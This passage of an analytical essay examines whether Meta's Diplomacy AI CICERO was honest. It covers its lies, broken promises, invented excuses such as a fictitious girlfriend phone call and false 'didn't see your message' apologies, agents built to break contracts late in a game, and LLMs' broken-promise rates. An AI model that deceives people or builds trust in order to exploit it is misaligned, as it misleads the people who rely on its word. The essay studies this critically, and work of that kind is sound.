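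People marked their own lies, labeling 273 of their messages to CICERO and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each number by the messages people sent to that kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, so people still lied to CICERO more than twice as often. Many of these lies concerned alliances rather than particular moves, and the detector can't catch those. In a sample from four games, experts saw a lie in only 3 of the 75 messages that the senders had marked.

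Players suspected that 14.4% of CICERO's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But they were poor judges, catching only 5 of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. In a survey after the games, 17% agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, and 45% agreed that the human players did.

Players' guesses about who was a computer had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn of moves and 0.81 by the end of a game. The F-score combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of computers found, and a perfect score is 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify CICERO. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of CICERO, so if the score measures how well players found computers, someone who accused all six opponents would also score about 0.8. The score could have risen during the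 game because players judged better or because they accused more opponents.

### The case for tactics

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had the same chance. Per seat, CICERO won 20% of the time and people won at most 6%. With each of the seven powers, it finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

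Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute CICERO's strength to tactics because it kept winning even though it persuaded human players less than other humans did and many players distrusted it. Its success against opponents who knew about it also partly addresses the concern about secrecy in the league. However, as with SearchBot and the two champions, part of its advantage may come from having copies of itself in most of the seats at each table.

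The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO alone. In each game, three copies could communicate and four played without messages. The three used ordinary English, only messages with content that AMR could capture, or random messages from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, while the best form of communication added 0.2 compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Sensible messages thus had no measurable benefit over random ones, but the interval doesn't rule out a benefit of nearly a fifth of an average player's 4.9 centres. The comparison with random messages also doesn't show whether sending no messages hurts a player, as Brown and colleagues had found it did among CICEROs.

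Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, goes further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He calls what CICERO writes during a game "garbage" that doesn't reflect its actions, and says that it hardly reacts to other players. The measurements support a milder judgement. His own team found that CICERO's messages rarely contradicted its final orders, and its support orders in the league did change after negotiation. However, people's attempts to persuade CICERO succeeded only 8.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% for their attempts to persuade each other.

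### Cooperation that the persuasion measure misses

A defender of CICERO's dialogue can reply that its messages secure cooperation without changing anyone's planned orders. If England has no firm plan against France, a friendly exchange each turn might keep it from attacking. England would then enter the same harmless orders before and after the negotiation, and the measure would find no persuasion. Because the measure captures only changes within a single turn, it also misses how trust built in 1901 affects the orders planned in 1902.

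CICERO's design makes such cases likely. It proposes orders that it already expects the recipient to consider, and a proposal that matches the recipient's plan can't count as persuasion. Such a proposal may still be useful, because a French player who knows that England will give support can safely rely on it.

The reply is plausible, and the simulated games show that staying silent can hurt a player's results. But about half of the players surveyed said they had not been able to make plans with the AIs. Friendly relations can hardly explain CICERO's 20 wins if so many people could not plan with it, though its copies may have cooperated well with one another.

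Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, came closer to separating the effects of words and moves. Over 12 games, they gave 41 people advice generated by CICERO, randomizing each turn whether a player saw suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. In a regression on centres gained per turn, both kinds of advice together were associated with the best results, followed by moves alone. Messages alone were associated with worse results. This pattern is consistent with CICERO's words helping mainly when they accompany its moves. But beginners used only 6% of the suggested messages and experienced players 3%, so the study is weak evidence of what sending them would have done. Advice from one turn could also affect results in the next, whatever the player saw then.

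### An experiment to separate the two

The missing test would have CICERO play with people and vary only its messages. One version would negotiate normally. Another would read incoming messages and plan as usual but send nothing. People may distrust a player for being silent, so a third version would chat pleasantly and often without referring to any plan. If the silent version scored as well as the normal one, the moves would explain CICERO's results. If the silent version scored worse but the chatty one matched the normal one, the benefit would come from keeping in touch rather than from the link between messages and plans. If the normal version outscored the chatty one, that would be evidence that the content of the messages matters. Each game should have just one CICERO, and all players should receive the same information about whether an AI is present.

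Wongkamjan and colleagues plan something similar, with 5 to 10 games in which CICERO sends people only information about moves. That is too few games, because even if CICERO's true chance of winning stayed at 20 in 24, it would win six or fewer games out of ten about 7% of the time. With scores as variable as Diplodocus's, each version would need about 60 games for a ten-point difference to reach two standard errors, and about 250 for a five-point difference.

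Randomising single conversations would produce data faster. Each turn, researchers could block CICERO's messages to one randomly chosen neighbour and compare how often that neighbour attacked or supported CICERO with how often neighbours who received messages did. Unlike the persuasion measure, this comparison would capture attacks that messages prevented. It would miss the effect of trust that takes several turns to build, so the researchers would have to block all messages to some neighbours for the whole game.

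## Was CICERO honest?

The rules of Diplomacy allow players to lie, but CICERO's honesty became controversial because Meta had presented it as an achievement, and researchers who later read the published games found messages that looked like lies. Meta and its critics largely agree on what CICERO wrote, but disagree about what counts as a lie and what CICERO was planning when it sent the messages.

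### What Meta claimed

The most cautious claim is in the CICERO paper, where Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled the dialogue so that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They concede that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Members of the team made stronger claims elsewhere. Mike Lewis, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a post that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", but that it sometimes changes its mind. On 8 December 2022, the team answered questions on Reddit under the name MetaAI_Official. According to one answer, CICERO doesn't always do what it has discussed with a player, because it may change its mind, but it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a co-author and three-time Diplomacy world champion, added that CICERO had only ever lied by accident. He said it meant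 its messages when it sent them and later changed its plan.

Meta also advertised honesty as a strength. A video on its *AI GAMEPLAY* page is titled "Using honesty as a tactic", and Vice wrote in 2023 that "Cicero does not lie". But the team acknowledged that CICERO withheld information. Goff told Vice that it tended not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes a statement that the bot "will strategically leave out information" in some situations.

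The paper concedes that some messages contradicted CICERO's plan when it sent them. If so, Goff was wrong that CICERO meant everything it wrote. The claims by Lewis and on Reddit are harder to test because they include the word "intentionally". Refuting them would take both a false message and an account of what an intention is in a program.

### Four ways to mislead

A speaker lies by saying something they do not believe or making a promise they do not intend to keep. A broken promise is one the speaker fails to keep, even if they meant it when they made it. Withholding means leaving out something the other player would want to know, without saying anything false. A language model can also produce an ungrounded falsehood, a false statement with no belief or plan behind it, because people often write statements like it.

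CICERO may or may not have intentions, but the orders it currently plans to give are a reasonable substitute. By this test, a promise is a lie if it contradicts those orders when CICERO sends it, even if a fault in the language model caused the contradiction. In the examples below, CICERO plays France.

| Kind | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | France promises to leave Edinburgh alone while its planned orders include an attack there | The message and the planned orders at that moment |
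| Broken promise | France promises to leave Edinburgh alone, then attacks it | The message and the final orders |
| Withholding | France plans to attack Edinburgh and doesn't answer England's question about it | The conversation and the planned orders |
| Ungrounded falsehood | France explains a late reply by saying that it was at dinner | The message and some knowledge of how CICERO works |

A record of messages and final orders can therefore prove a broken promise, but it can't prove a lie about future moves.

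CICERO's error rates suggest that it told some lies in this technical sense. In its makers' tests, 2% to 7% of messages contradicted its plan before filtering, and the filter meant to catch these contradictions missed about a third of them in testing. If the same rates held in the league, about 40 to 130 of CICERO's 5,277 messages contradicted its plan, or roughly one to three per game. This is a rough estimate, and some of those messages were probably slips that misled nobody.

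### The promise to England

Park, Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known case against Meta's claims in *AI Deception* (2023), a later version of which appeared in the journal *Patterns* (2024). They define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals, only to behave regularly in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. They consider a promise honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it.

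Their main example comes from a league game in which CICERO, as France, finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. CICERO first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought France was supporting him.

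Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, meaning that CICERO never intended to keep its promise. They argue that a change of mind can't explain the broken promise, because CICERO planned the betrayal with Germany before it allied itself with England.

If they are right, this was a lie. The promise can't be excused as a vague statement about how France might react, because players reveal their orders simultaneously and France has to order the support in advance to defend the North Sea against an invasion.

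However, CICERO recomputes its plan after every message, so it could have switched from Germany's side to England's and back. Suppose that supporting England has an expected score of 0.250 and helping Germany has one of 0.254. CICERO picks the orders with the highest value of expected score + 0.003 · ln τ, where τ is the probability that people would give those orders after the same conversations. A friendly exchange with either country raises τ for the orders that favour it, which can change CICERO's choice.

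| Latest exchange | τ for supporting England | τ for helping Germany | Value of supporting England | Value of helping Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with Germany | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.2452 | 0.2525 |
| with England | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.2489 | 0.2471 |
| with Germany again | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.2452 | 0.2525 |

In this invented case, CICERO plans to help Germany, then to support England, then to help Germany again, and each message matches its plan at the time. This can happen only when the two options have similar scores. If helping Germany were worth 0.270, CICERO would plan to do so throughout, and its promise to England would be false. The language model would have written that promise despite receiving the true plan, and the filter would have failed to catch it.

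In a premeditated scheme, some part of CICERO would have to make the promise in order to get England to leave the North Sea exposed. But CICERO never gives its language model a false plan to write from, and its intents contain only orders, so it can't plan for England to hold a false belief. The language model could have written the remark about what England thought without such a plan, even though it sounds like a confession. The model sees all of CICERO's conversations, and it learned to write from games in which people tell their allies whom they have fooled.

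The messages are therefore good evidence that CICERO misled England, but weak evidence that it had planned to. Comparing the promise with the orders CICERO was planning at the time would show whether it lied. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged CICERO's intents in their own games, so researchers can make this comparison when they run the system.

Other accounts leave out this uncertainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats as fact that CICERO engaged in premeditated deception by planning fake alliances. Park and colleagues themselves called CICERO "a master of deception" in *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation. They too have an interest in the dispute, because several worked at the Center for AI Safety and their paper uses CICERO as evidence for regulating AI systems that can deceive.

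### Agreements that outlast the turn

Park and colleagues also describe a game in which CICERO, as Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. In the game with the North Sea promise, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides keep free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

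The message and the attack on Russia are enough to establish a broken promise. The case of the demilitarised zone is less clear. CICERO's proposal to Germany shows that it no longer meant to keep the peace, but the promise was broken only if France then moved into the zone or attacked.

It is hard to say whether CICERO was sincere when it made these agreements, because they usually cover several turns and CICERO plans only the current one. A model that imitates people supplies the intents for later turns. CICERO's promise of peace for the next year therefore reflects what people in its position tend to do, rather than a prediction of what its own search will choose. When that year comes, the search isn't constrained by the promise.

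In one conversation that Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta present as an example of successful coordination, CICERO, playing Austria, encourages Italy to attack Turkey. Italy likes the idea but says that it will need Austria's help in 1902. CICERO replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" It may well have helped when the time came, but it had not used search to work out any orders for 1902, so it could not have established whether helping would be worthwhile. A person who gave the same answer without having decided to help would also mislead Italy, although the answer would be hard to call a lie.

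CICERO's explanation to Russia has a similar weakness. The language model wrote a plausible excuse based on the conversation, the board, recent orders and the current plan. It doesn't receive the search's earlier predictions of other players' moves or the reasons for CICERO's past moves. The search may have predicted a Russian attack, so the excuse could have been true, but only by coincidence.

### The phone call

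In the third example, CICERO's computers went down for ten minutes. When CICERO came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have helped CICERO by making it seem more human and so more trustworthy.

CICERO's statement about a phone call was plainly false, but the falsehood was ungrounded, not planned. Intents contain only orders, so CICERO had no plan to hide the breakdown, and the language model had no information that one had occurred. People in online games often explain an absence by mentioning a phone call, and the model had learned to imitate them. CICERO's makers had tried to block personal claims of this kind with a list of words and phrases, but this one got through.

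The origin of CICERO's excuse makes little difference to the player who believed it. The excuse gave that player a false belief about whom they were dealing with, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception focuses on such effects. But the definition also requires deception to be systematic, and one excuse after one breakdown doesn't establish a pattern. Park and colleagues suggest how the excuse may have helped CICERO, but they don't show that it did.

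Park and colleagues took this example from a public post by Emily Dinan, a lead author of the CICERO paper, so Meta's researchers were hardly trying to conceal it.

### Is changing a plan the same as lying?

In 2022, before Park and colleagues published their paper, Meta's team explained CICERO's broken promises as changes of mind. This explanation relies on the ordinary distinction between lying and changing your mind. Someone who agrees to share a taxi and then gets a lift from a friend hasn't lied, even if the other person is annoyed.

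However, CICERO's plans change far more easily than a person's. It sent and received 292 messages per game on average, and league games had at most 16 turns of regular moves. That comes to about 18 messages per turn, so in a five-minute negotiation CICERO reconsidered its orders about every 16 seconds. It probably kept much the same plan most of the time, but it never treated an earlier promise as settled.

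Someone who makes a promise normally tells the listener their current plan and gives the listener reason to believe they will resist changing it. England may leave a province undefended because France has promised not to attack it. If France meant only that attacking was not its best option when it made the promise, England has overestimated how far it can rely on that promise, and France has done nothing to correct the mistake.

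People who change their plans can also warn those who rely on them, as the taxi passenger can by sending a message before the other person is left waiting. CICERO has no list of promises to check, so a change of plan doesn't prompt it to warn anyone. If it does write to England again, the message should fit the new plan, but CICERO's value filter tends to remove messages that would reveal an attack. England can therefore be left with an uncorrected promise that was sincere when CICERO made it but no longer reflects the plan, and be misled as badly as if CICERO had lied.

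This weakens Meta's defence, but doesn't make every change of plan deceptive. Human players also reconsider when new offers arrive, and expect others to do the same. CICERO differs from them in degree, depending on how large a gain it took for CICERO to break its word.

### The price of a broken promise

CICERO isn't entirely free to ignore its promises. The 0.003 · ln τ term gives them some weight, because people often do what they have said they will do, so a promise usually raises τ for the promised orders. If people in the same position would keep the promise with probability 0.9 and break it in a particular way with probability 0.01, the difference between the two penalties is

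0.003 · (ln 0.9 − ln 0.01) = 0.003 · ln 90 = 0.0135

Scores run from 0 to 1, so CICERO breaks its promise if it expects to gain more than 1.35 percentage points of the final score. The required gain changes only slowly with the probabilities:

| Probability that people keep the promise | Probability of the breach | Gain needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.35 |
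| 0.99 | 0.001 | 2.07 |

This is a small amount. Suppose that the seven players hold 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 3 centres. With squared scoring, a player with six centres has 36/176, or 20.5%, of the score. If that player takes one centre from a player with five and the game ends there, the share rises by 6.8 points to 49/180, or 27.2%. A breach that raises the chance of taking the centre by 20 percentage points is therefore worth about 1.35 points, enough to offset the penalty in the middle row.

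The penalty applies to any unusual choice, whether or not CICERO has promised anything. It also depends on how often people break promises in similar positions. If most people would attack a defenceless neighbour despite a promise, the penalty can favour the attack. The value network doesn't penalise broken promises, because its input doesn't include the messages.

A larger λ would make promises more binding. At λ = 0.022, the breach in the middle row would have to bring 10 points. But CICERO would also follow human habits more closely, including bad ones, when no promise was involved. Its makers used a small λ for the final choice so that CICERO could depart from human play when its search found something better.

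CICERO's design made broken promises predictable, but Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it broke about as many per game as people did. They still list consistency between words and actions among the skills a system would need to master Diplomacy.

### Silence and excuses

Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, the expert player and co-author of the CICERO paper, as saying that CICERO generally would not lie about what it was doing. In his account, it misled people by going silent. When it planned to attack a player, or do something else the player would dislike, it stopped writing to that player. It sometimes also did this when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for CICERO.

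If CICERO was still working with the player, it would often begin the next turn with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and claim that it would have changed its orders if it had. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well as long as CICERO didn't use the excuse repeatedly on the same person. Players often accepted it as an understandable mistake and kept cooperating, which left CICERO better off.

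CICERO withheld information by not replying, but its apology for the silence was false. It takes every message into account when it recomputes its plan, so it had processed the player's message unless the message arrived too late. It had also already chosen its preferred orders. Zijlstra presumes that the excuse came from the training data, where people often write something similar after not replying. That makes it an ungrounded falsehood like the phone call, but a more serious one, because it concerned the game and helped repair an alliance after CICERO had let its partner down.

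Zijlstra has an interest in CICERO's reputation, so his testimony is most credible where it could damage that reputation, as with the false apologies. But he is recalling games from several years earlier, and he gives no count of the false apologies.

His explanation of CICERO's silence, which left the other player without warning, also doesn't quite match the published design. He says CICERO generated honest messages, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all. In that design, the filter drops only the three worst of eight candidates and CICERO sends one of the others, so this filter could not silence CICERO by itself. The other filters could have rejected every candidate, or the network that decides when to write may have copied people's habit of not writing to players they are about to attack. An earlier version of CICERO may also have worked differently.

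The value filter still matters to the question of honesty, because it is the one part of CICERO that judges messages by how the recipient will react. In the earlier example, an attack on Edinburgh was worth 0.24 to France if England left it undefended and 0.18 if England defended, or 0.222 on average after a vague message. Now suppose that the language model has also written a false promise to withdraw, and the filter for contradictions has missed it. If England then defends only 10% of the time, the plan is worth

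0.9 · 0.24 + 0.1 · 0.18 = 0.234

The false promise ranks highest. CICERO picks at random among the five remaining messages, so it doesn't seek out the promise, but the chance of sending it rises from one in eight to one in five. The filter therefore makes a usefully misleading message more likely to be sent, provided that the message has already passed the earlier checks. The filter applies in only about 15% of situations, so its main effect is to suppress truths that would hurt CICERO's position.

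### Did CICERO learn to deceive?

Park and colleagues write that systems such as CICERO learned to deceive in order to win. Dharna and colleagues also say that CICERO learned to exploit features of the negotiation. But Goff told Vice that CICERO had learned, as the best human players do, that lying is a poor strategy.

CICERO's training doesn't support either version, because CICERO couldn't learn from its own games whether lying or honesty worked better. Self-play taught it which positions and orders are valuable, but those games contained no messages. Its language model learned to reproduce what people wrote, with no reward for winning. Its developers decided that messages should follow its plans, and they added the value filter. Much of its other behavior in conversation came from the lies, excuses and silences in human games.

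Park and colleagues also write that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the data. Meta used that subset to train only the network that labelled messages with intents, not the language model that wrote CICERO's messages.

Goff also claimed that CICERO performed better when it didn't lie, which is plausible for experienced players, who may meet the same opponents again. He said this was true even when CICERO openly announced its attacks. But in the published tests among programs, messages that followed CICERO's plans showed no advantage over messages written without plans or filters. Those tests didn't measure the effect of lying itself. The final version of CICERO also filtered out some of the openness that Goff praised.

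Imitation can still reproduce deception that works. People apologise for not having seen a message because others tend to forgive it, so an agent that copies the apology often gets the same benefit without calculating it. Such cases fit the definition in *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, which counts a system as deceptive when it induces false beliefs that secure an outcome that benefits it. The definition is based on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. An animal's false signal can mislead a rival without the animal planning to do so.

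By that standard, CICERO's habitual apologies are better evidence of deception than the three examples from Park and colleagues, because Zijlstra describes a repeated pattern with a clear benefit. Meta asked instead whether messages matched CICERO's current plan, and by that test "largely honest" fairly describes what CICERO said about its moves for the current turn. The phrase fits its promises about later turns and its explanations of past behaviour much less well, because neither came from its plans.

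Lewis's claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab is harder to defend. A backstab in Diplomacy is an attack on an ally. CICERO may have been sincere when it made an alliance, but its attacks on allies were intentional, because it chose them through search after taking its friendly conversations into account. Park and colleagues go to the other extreme by calling CICERO "an expert liar", which suggests that it was skilled at choosing useful falsehoods. No part of its training developed that skill.

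### The players who did not know

Meta's researchers were responsible for the largest false belief in the league, which was that all seven players in a game were human. The website had a general notice about AI research, but players weren't told that a program was in their game, and usernames were hidden during play. After the study, the researchers told all players that CICERO had taken part.

The team had understandable reasons for secrecy. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person and to keep players from treating it differently. The risk to participants was small, since a league game lasted about two hours and the worst likely outcome was losing to an opponent they would have preferred not to play. Researchers in other fields sometimes withhold a study's purpose for similar reasons and explain it afterwards.

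Diplomacy players accept that their opponents may lie about alliances and moves, but they don't necessarily accept being misled about whether an opponent is a person. Someone who plays to meet people, or who takes betrayal personally, may object to having spent an evening negotiating with a program. A general notice on the website gives players little chance to refuse a particular game, and telling them afterwards comes too late for them to decline.

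The secrecy also made some of CICERO's falsehoods hard to avoid. When the player asked where it had been during the breakdown, a full and honest answer about failed computers would have exposed it as an AI and ended the test. CICERO could have said only that it was back, but it invented a girlfriend instead. The study's design is partly responsible for that falsehood, even though nobody at Meta wrote the message.

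Park and colleagues recommend "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to distinguish AI systems and their output clearly from people. A strict version would probably have ruled out the league as Meta ran it. Researchers could still have measured how well CICERO played, as Wongkamjan and colleagues later did with people who knew they were facing a program. They could also have asked players to agree in advance to a series of games in which any opponent might be an AI. These players would have been more suspicious, so it would have been harder for CICERO to pass as human, but each could have chosen whether to take part.

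## What do game-playing agents show about strategic deception?

Much of the dispute over CICERO is about what counts as deception. The same question is simpler in poker, because a bluff involves no words.

### Is a poker bluff deception?

Bluffing is arguably deception, because it profits from what the opponent can't see. In the earlier one-bet game, the bettor has a losing hand half of the time, but at equilibrium only one bet in three is a bluff. A bet lowers the caller's estimate of the probability that the bettor has a losing hand from 1/2 to 1/3. When the bettor is bluffing, this moves the estimate away from the truth, and the bettor wins the pot if the caller folds. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, count hiding information as a form of deception. By that standard, Pluribus deceives all the time, since it balances its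 play to avoid revealing its cards.

The caller's estimate of 1/3 is correct over many deals. The bettor could publish the bluffing rate before the game and still average 0.75 chips per deal, because nothing the caller does can lower that average. A lie, by contrast, fails if it is disclosed in advance. If France told England that its next promise would be false, the promise would achieve nothing.

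A bluff can mislead a player even though the rules invite it, just as a magician's audience agrees to be fooled and is still fooled. Defenders of bluffing also appeal to the rules, but the rules only explain why nobody at the table has grounds for complaint.

A single bluff can leave an opponent with a worse estimate of the bettor's hand, but the equilibrium policy behind it creates no false beliefs in an opponent who knows how often it bluffs. Against such an opponent, equilibrium bluffing falls outside Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which requires systematic false beliefs. But real opponents often don't know the bluffing rate. Someone who wrongly thinks that only one bet in ten is a bluff will fold too often, and the same bluffs then exploit a false belief. Libratus didn't choose its bluffs to exploit such beliefs, since it planned for an opponent who responds perfectly.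 It also didn't lie in the sense used here, because a bettor makes no statement about the cards and no promise.

### When free messages carry information

In the small game, a bluffer loses a chip whenever the caller calls, but sending a message in Diplomacy carries no penalty in itself, and no rule holds the sender to it. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic analysis in 1982. Cheap talk is informative only if the sender has some reason to send different messages in different situations.

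In the matching game, where both players score only if they choose the same side, the listener can believe "I'll play left" because the speaker also wants to play left if the listener does. In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the listener has no reason to believe "I'll play rock." If a message led the listener to a choice that suited the speaker, the listener would do better to ignore it.

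Diplomacy falls between these cases. Suppose that France and England can each withdraw a fleet from the Channel or attack, with these scores for France and England:

| | England withdraws | England attacks |
|---|---|---|
| France withdraws | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| France attacks | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

France does better if England withdraws, whether France itself withdraws (3 instead of 0) or attacks (5 instead of 2). France will therefore promise to withdraw whichever it plans to do, so England learns nothing from the promise. If they play only once, both attack, although both would prefer mutual withdrawal.

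The promise becomes informative if France has a reputation to lose. Say the same choice comes up every turn, another turn follows with probability p, and after a broken promise both sides attack for the rest of the game. Keeping the promise throughout is worth 3/(1 − p) to France. Breaking it now is worth 5 + 2p/(1 − p). Keeping it is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + 2p, or p ≥ 2/3

so France's word is good while the players expect at least three more turns, counting the current one. Near the end of the game, it isn't.

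### Programs that make and break deals

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem on the full board. It uses no-press agents that DeepMind had already trained, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, and keeps their networks fixed. Pairs of agents can make contracts that limit the orders each partner may give on the next turn.

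In one version, the only contract is peace. Neither partner may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. Each agent simulates the next turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that gives it a higher chance of winning. The contract takes effect if both propose it.

In the other version, a contract fixes every order of both partners. Each agent offers one contract to every other player and then picks a single contract from all those it has offered or received. A contract holds only if both partners pick it, so a greedy offer usually fails. To find offers that a partner will accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the deal with the highest value of

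(d₁ − q₁) · (d₂ − q₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the partners' chances of winning under the deal and q₁ and q₂ their chances without it. Suppose that France and England would each have a 14% chance without a deal. A deal that gives them 22% and 15% scores 8 · 1 = 8, and one that gives both 18% scores 4 · 4 = 16, so France proposes the even one. If England could get 17% by dealing with Germany instead, that deal's score falls to 4 · 1 = 4. A deal with 16% for France and 20% for England then scores 2 · 3 = 6 and becomes the better proposal. The agents estimate such alternatives by simulating the bargaining among all seven players.

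Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding and mixed negotiating agents with silent ones. They then made the contracts non-binding and introduced agents that break them. A Simple Deviator accepts a contract and then plays as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract. It simulates many possible orders and chooses the best ones, whether or not they break the contract.

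Two other types defend themselves, and both behave like ordinary negotiators until a partner breaks a contract. A Binary Negotiator then refuses all further deals with that partner. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and chooses the orders with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α · chance of the player who broke the contract

with α = 1. If one set of orders gives it a 20% chance and leaves the other player with 25%, and another gives it 18% and leaves the other with 15%, the scores are −5 and +3. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second set and gives up two points of its own chances to cost the other player ten.

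The last type, the Learned Deviator, keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' power to retaliate is below another. From then on it acts as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tuned both thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

| Agent | Opponents | Wins per game, relative to an opponent |
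|---|---|---|
| Negotiator with binding peace contracts | silent agents | up to 1.56 times |
| Negotiator with binding contracts on all orders | silent agents | up to 2.49 times |
| Conditional Deviator | negotiators that keep every contract | two to three times |
| Conditional Deviator | a majority of Sanctioning Agents | less than 1 |
| Learned Deviator, peace contracts | six Sanctioning Agents | 1.017 times |
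| Learned Deviator, contracts on all orders | six Sanctioning Agents | 1.010 times |

The first four rows come from tests of 10,000 games for each mix of agents. Even the Simple Deviator, which doesn't try to exploit its partner's trust, clearly beat agents that keep their word. Sanctions worked better than refusing to deal with a contract-breaker. Refusal reduced the contract-breaker's advantage considerably, but it could still outperform the other agents when few of them refused.

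The Learned Deviator's edge is tiny and might not be real. If every game has one winner, a ratio of 1.017 means that it wins 14.5% of games and each opponent wins 14.3%. The researchers ran over 40,000 games per setting. With 40,000 games, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.014, and picking the best setting exaggerates the edge somewhat.

To get even this much, the agent kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the others. When it broke a contract, it did so on average on turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and on turn 93 of 110 with the others. It won slightly more than half of the games in which it broke one. The late timing matches the calculation for France and England, in which a promise loses its value as the game runs out. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive breach late in the game.

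### When honesty pays

Honesty was an advantage in these games when enough of the other players punished a breach and had time left to do it. It also helped that everyone could recognise a breach. A contract lists the permitted orders, so a partner can spot a breach just by comparing them with the orders given. Players can much more easily disagree about whether someone has broken a promise such as CICERO's "happy to do that", about help a year later.

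We can infer little about the Learned Deviator's disposition from its high rate of kept contracts. Over the first 80 turns, it usually behaves like an agent that never breaks a contract. An observer could tell the two apart only by examining the rule in its program or by seeing it in a situation where breaking a contract is to its advantage.

Punishment also has a weakness because it hurts the punisher, and the harm grows with the number of players who need punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because an agent can gain a little by breaking contracts itself or, when sanctioning would hurt it a lot, by leaving that to others. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a record of each player's past behaviour, could make honesty more stable.

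The researchers built the option of breaking contracts into the agents, so their experiment measures when breaking one is advantageous but doesn't test whether agents would discover that option on their own. The contracts were also formal, with no misunderstandings or persuasive language.

### Language models at the Diplomacy board

General-purpose language models can negotiate in English without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and collects each model's messages and orders. The models play without equilibrium search or the kind of fine-tuning DipLLM received. The model under test played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each game ended by the game year 1925, and each turn allowed three rounds of messages.

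A model's score is the number of years it survives plus its supply centres at the end, with a bonus for winning early. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and lists scores for 12. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 second with 40.6 and Google's Gemma-3-12b last with 29.4. The top models' scores have margins of error of about three points, so their order is uncertain.

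The researchers measured broken promises for only four models, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from France's messages and classified it, and a second copy decided whether France's next orders kept it. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. It depended heavily on what the model had promised:

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
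|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 made far more promises to attack together than the other models, which raised its overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, it would still have broken about 48% of them, so the mix explains only a small part of the difference.

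Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would restrict them most. But some of the broken promises must be mistakes, because joint attacks and support are also the hardest promises to carry out. France can stay neutral by doing nothing, while support needs an order that names another player's unit and its exact move. The instructions for choosing orders told the models that the list of possible orders left out support for other powers' units and that they should work out those orders themselves. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders from the models that Duffy and colleagues examined.

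The judge introduces further errors. Its instructions counted phrases like "Let's…" and "We should…" as implicit promises, though many of these are only suggestions. As a check, the researchers ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three levels of randomness, and the answers agreed 84% of the time. This measures only how consistent GPT-4o is with itself, so a person might still disagree with its answers.

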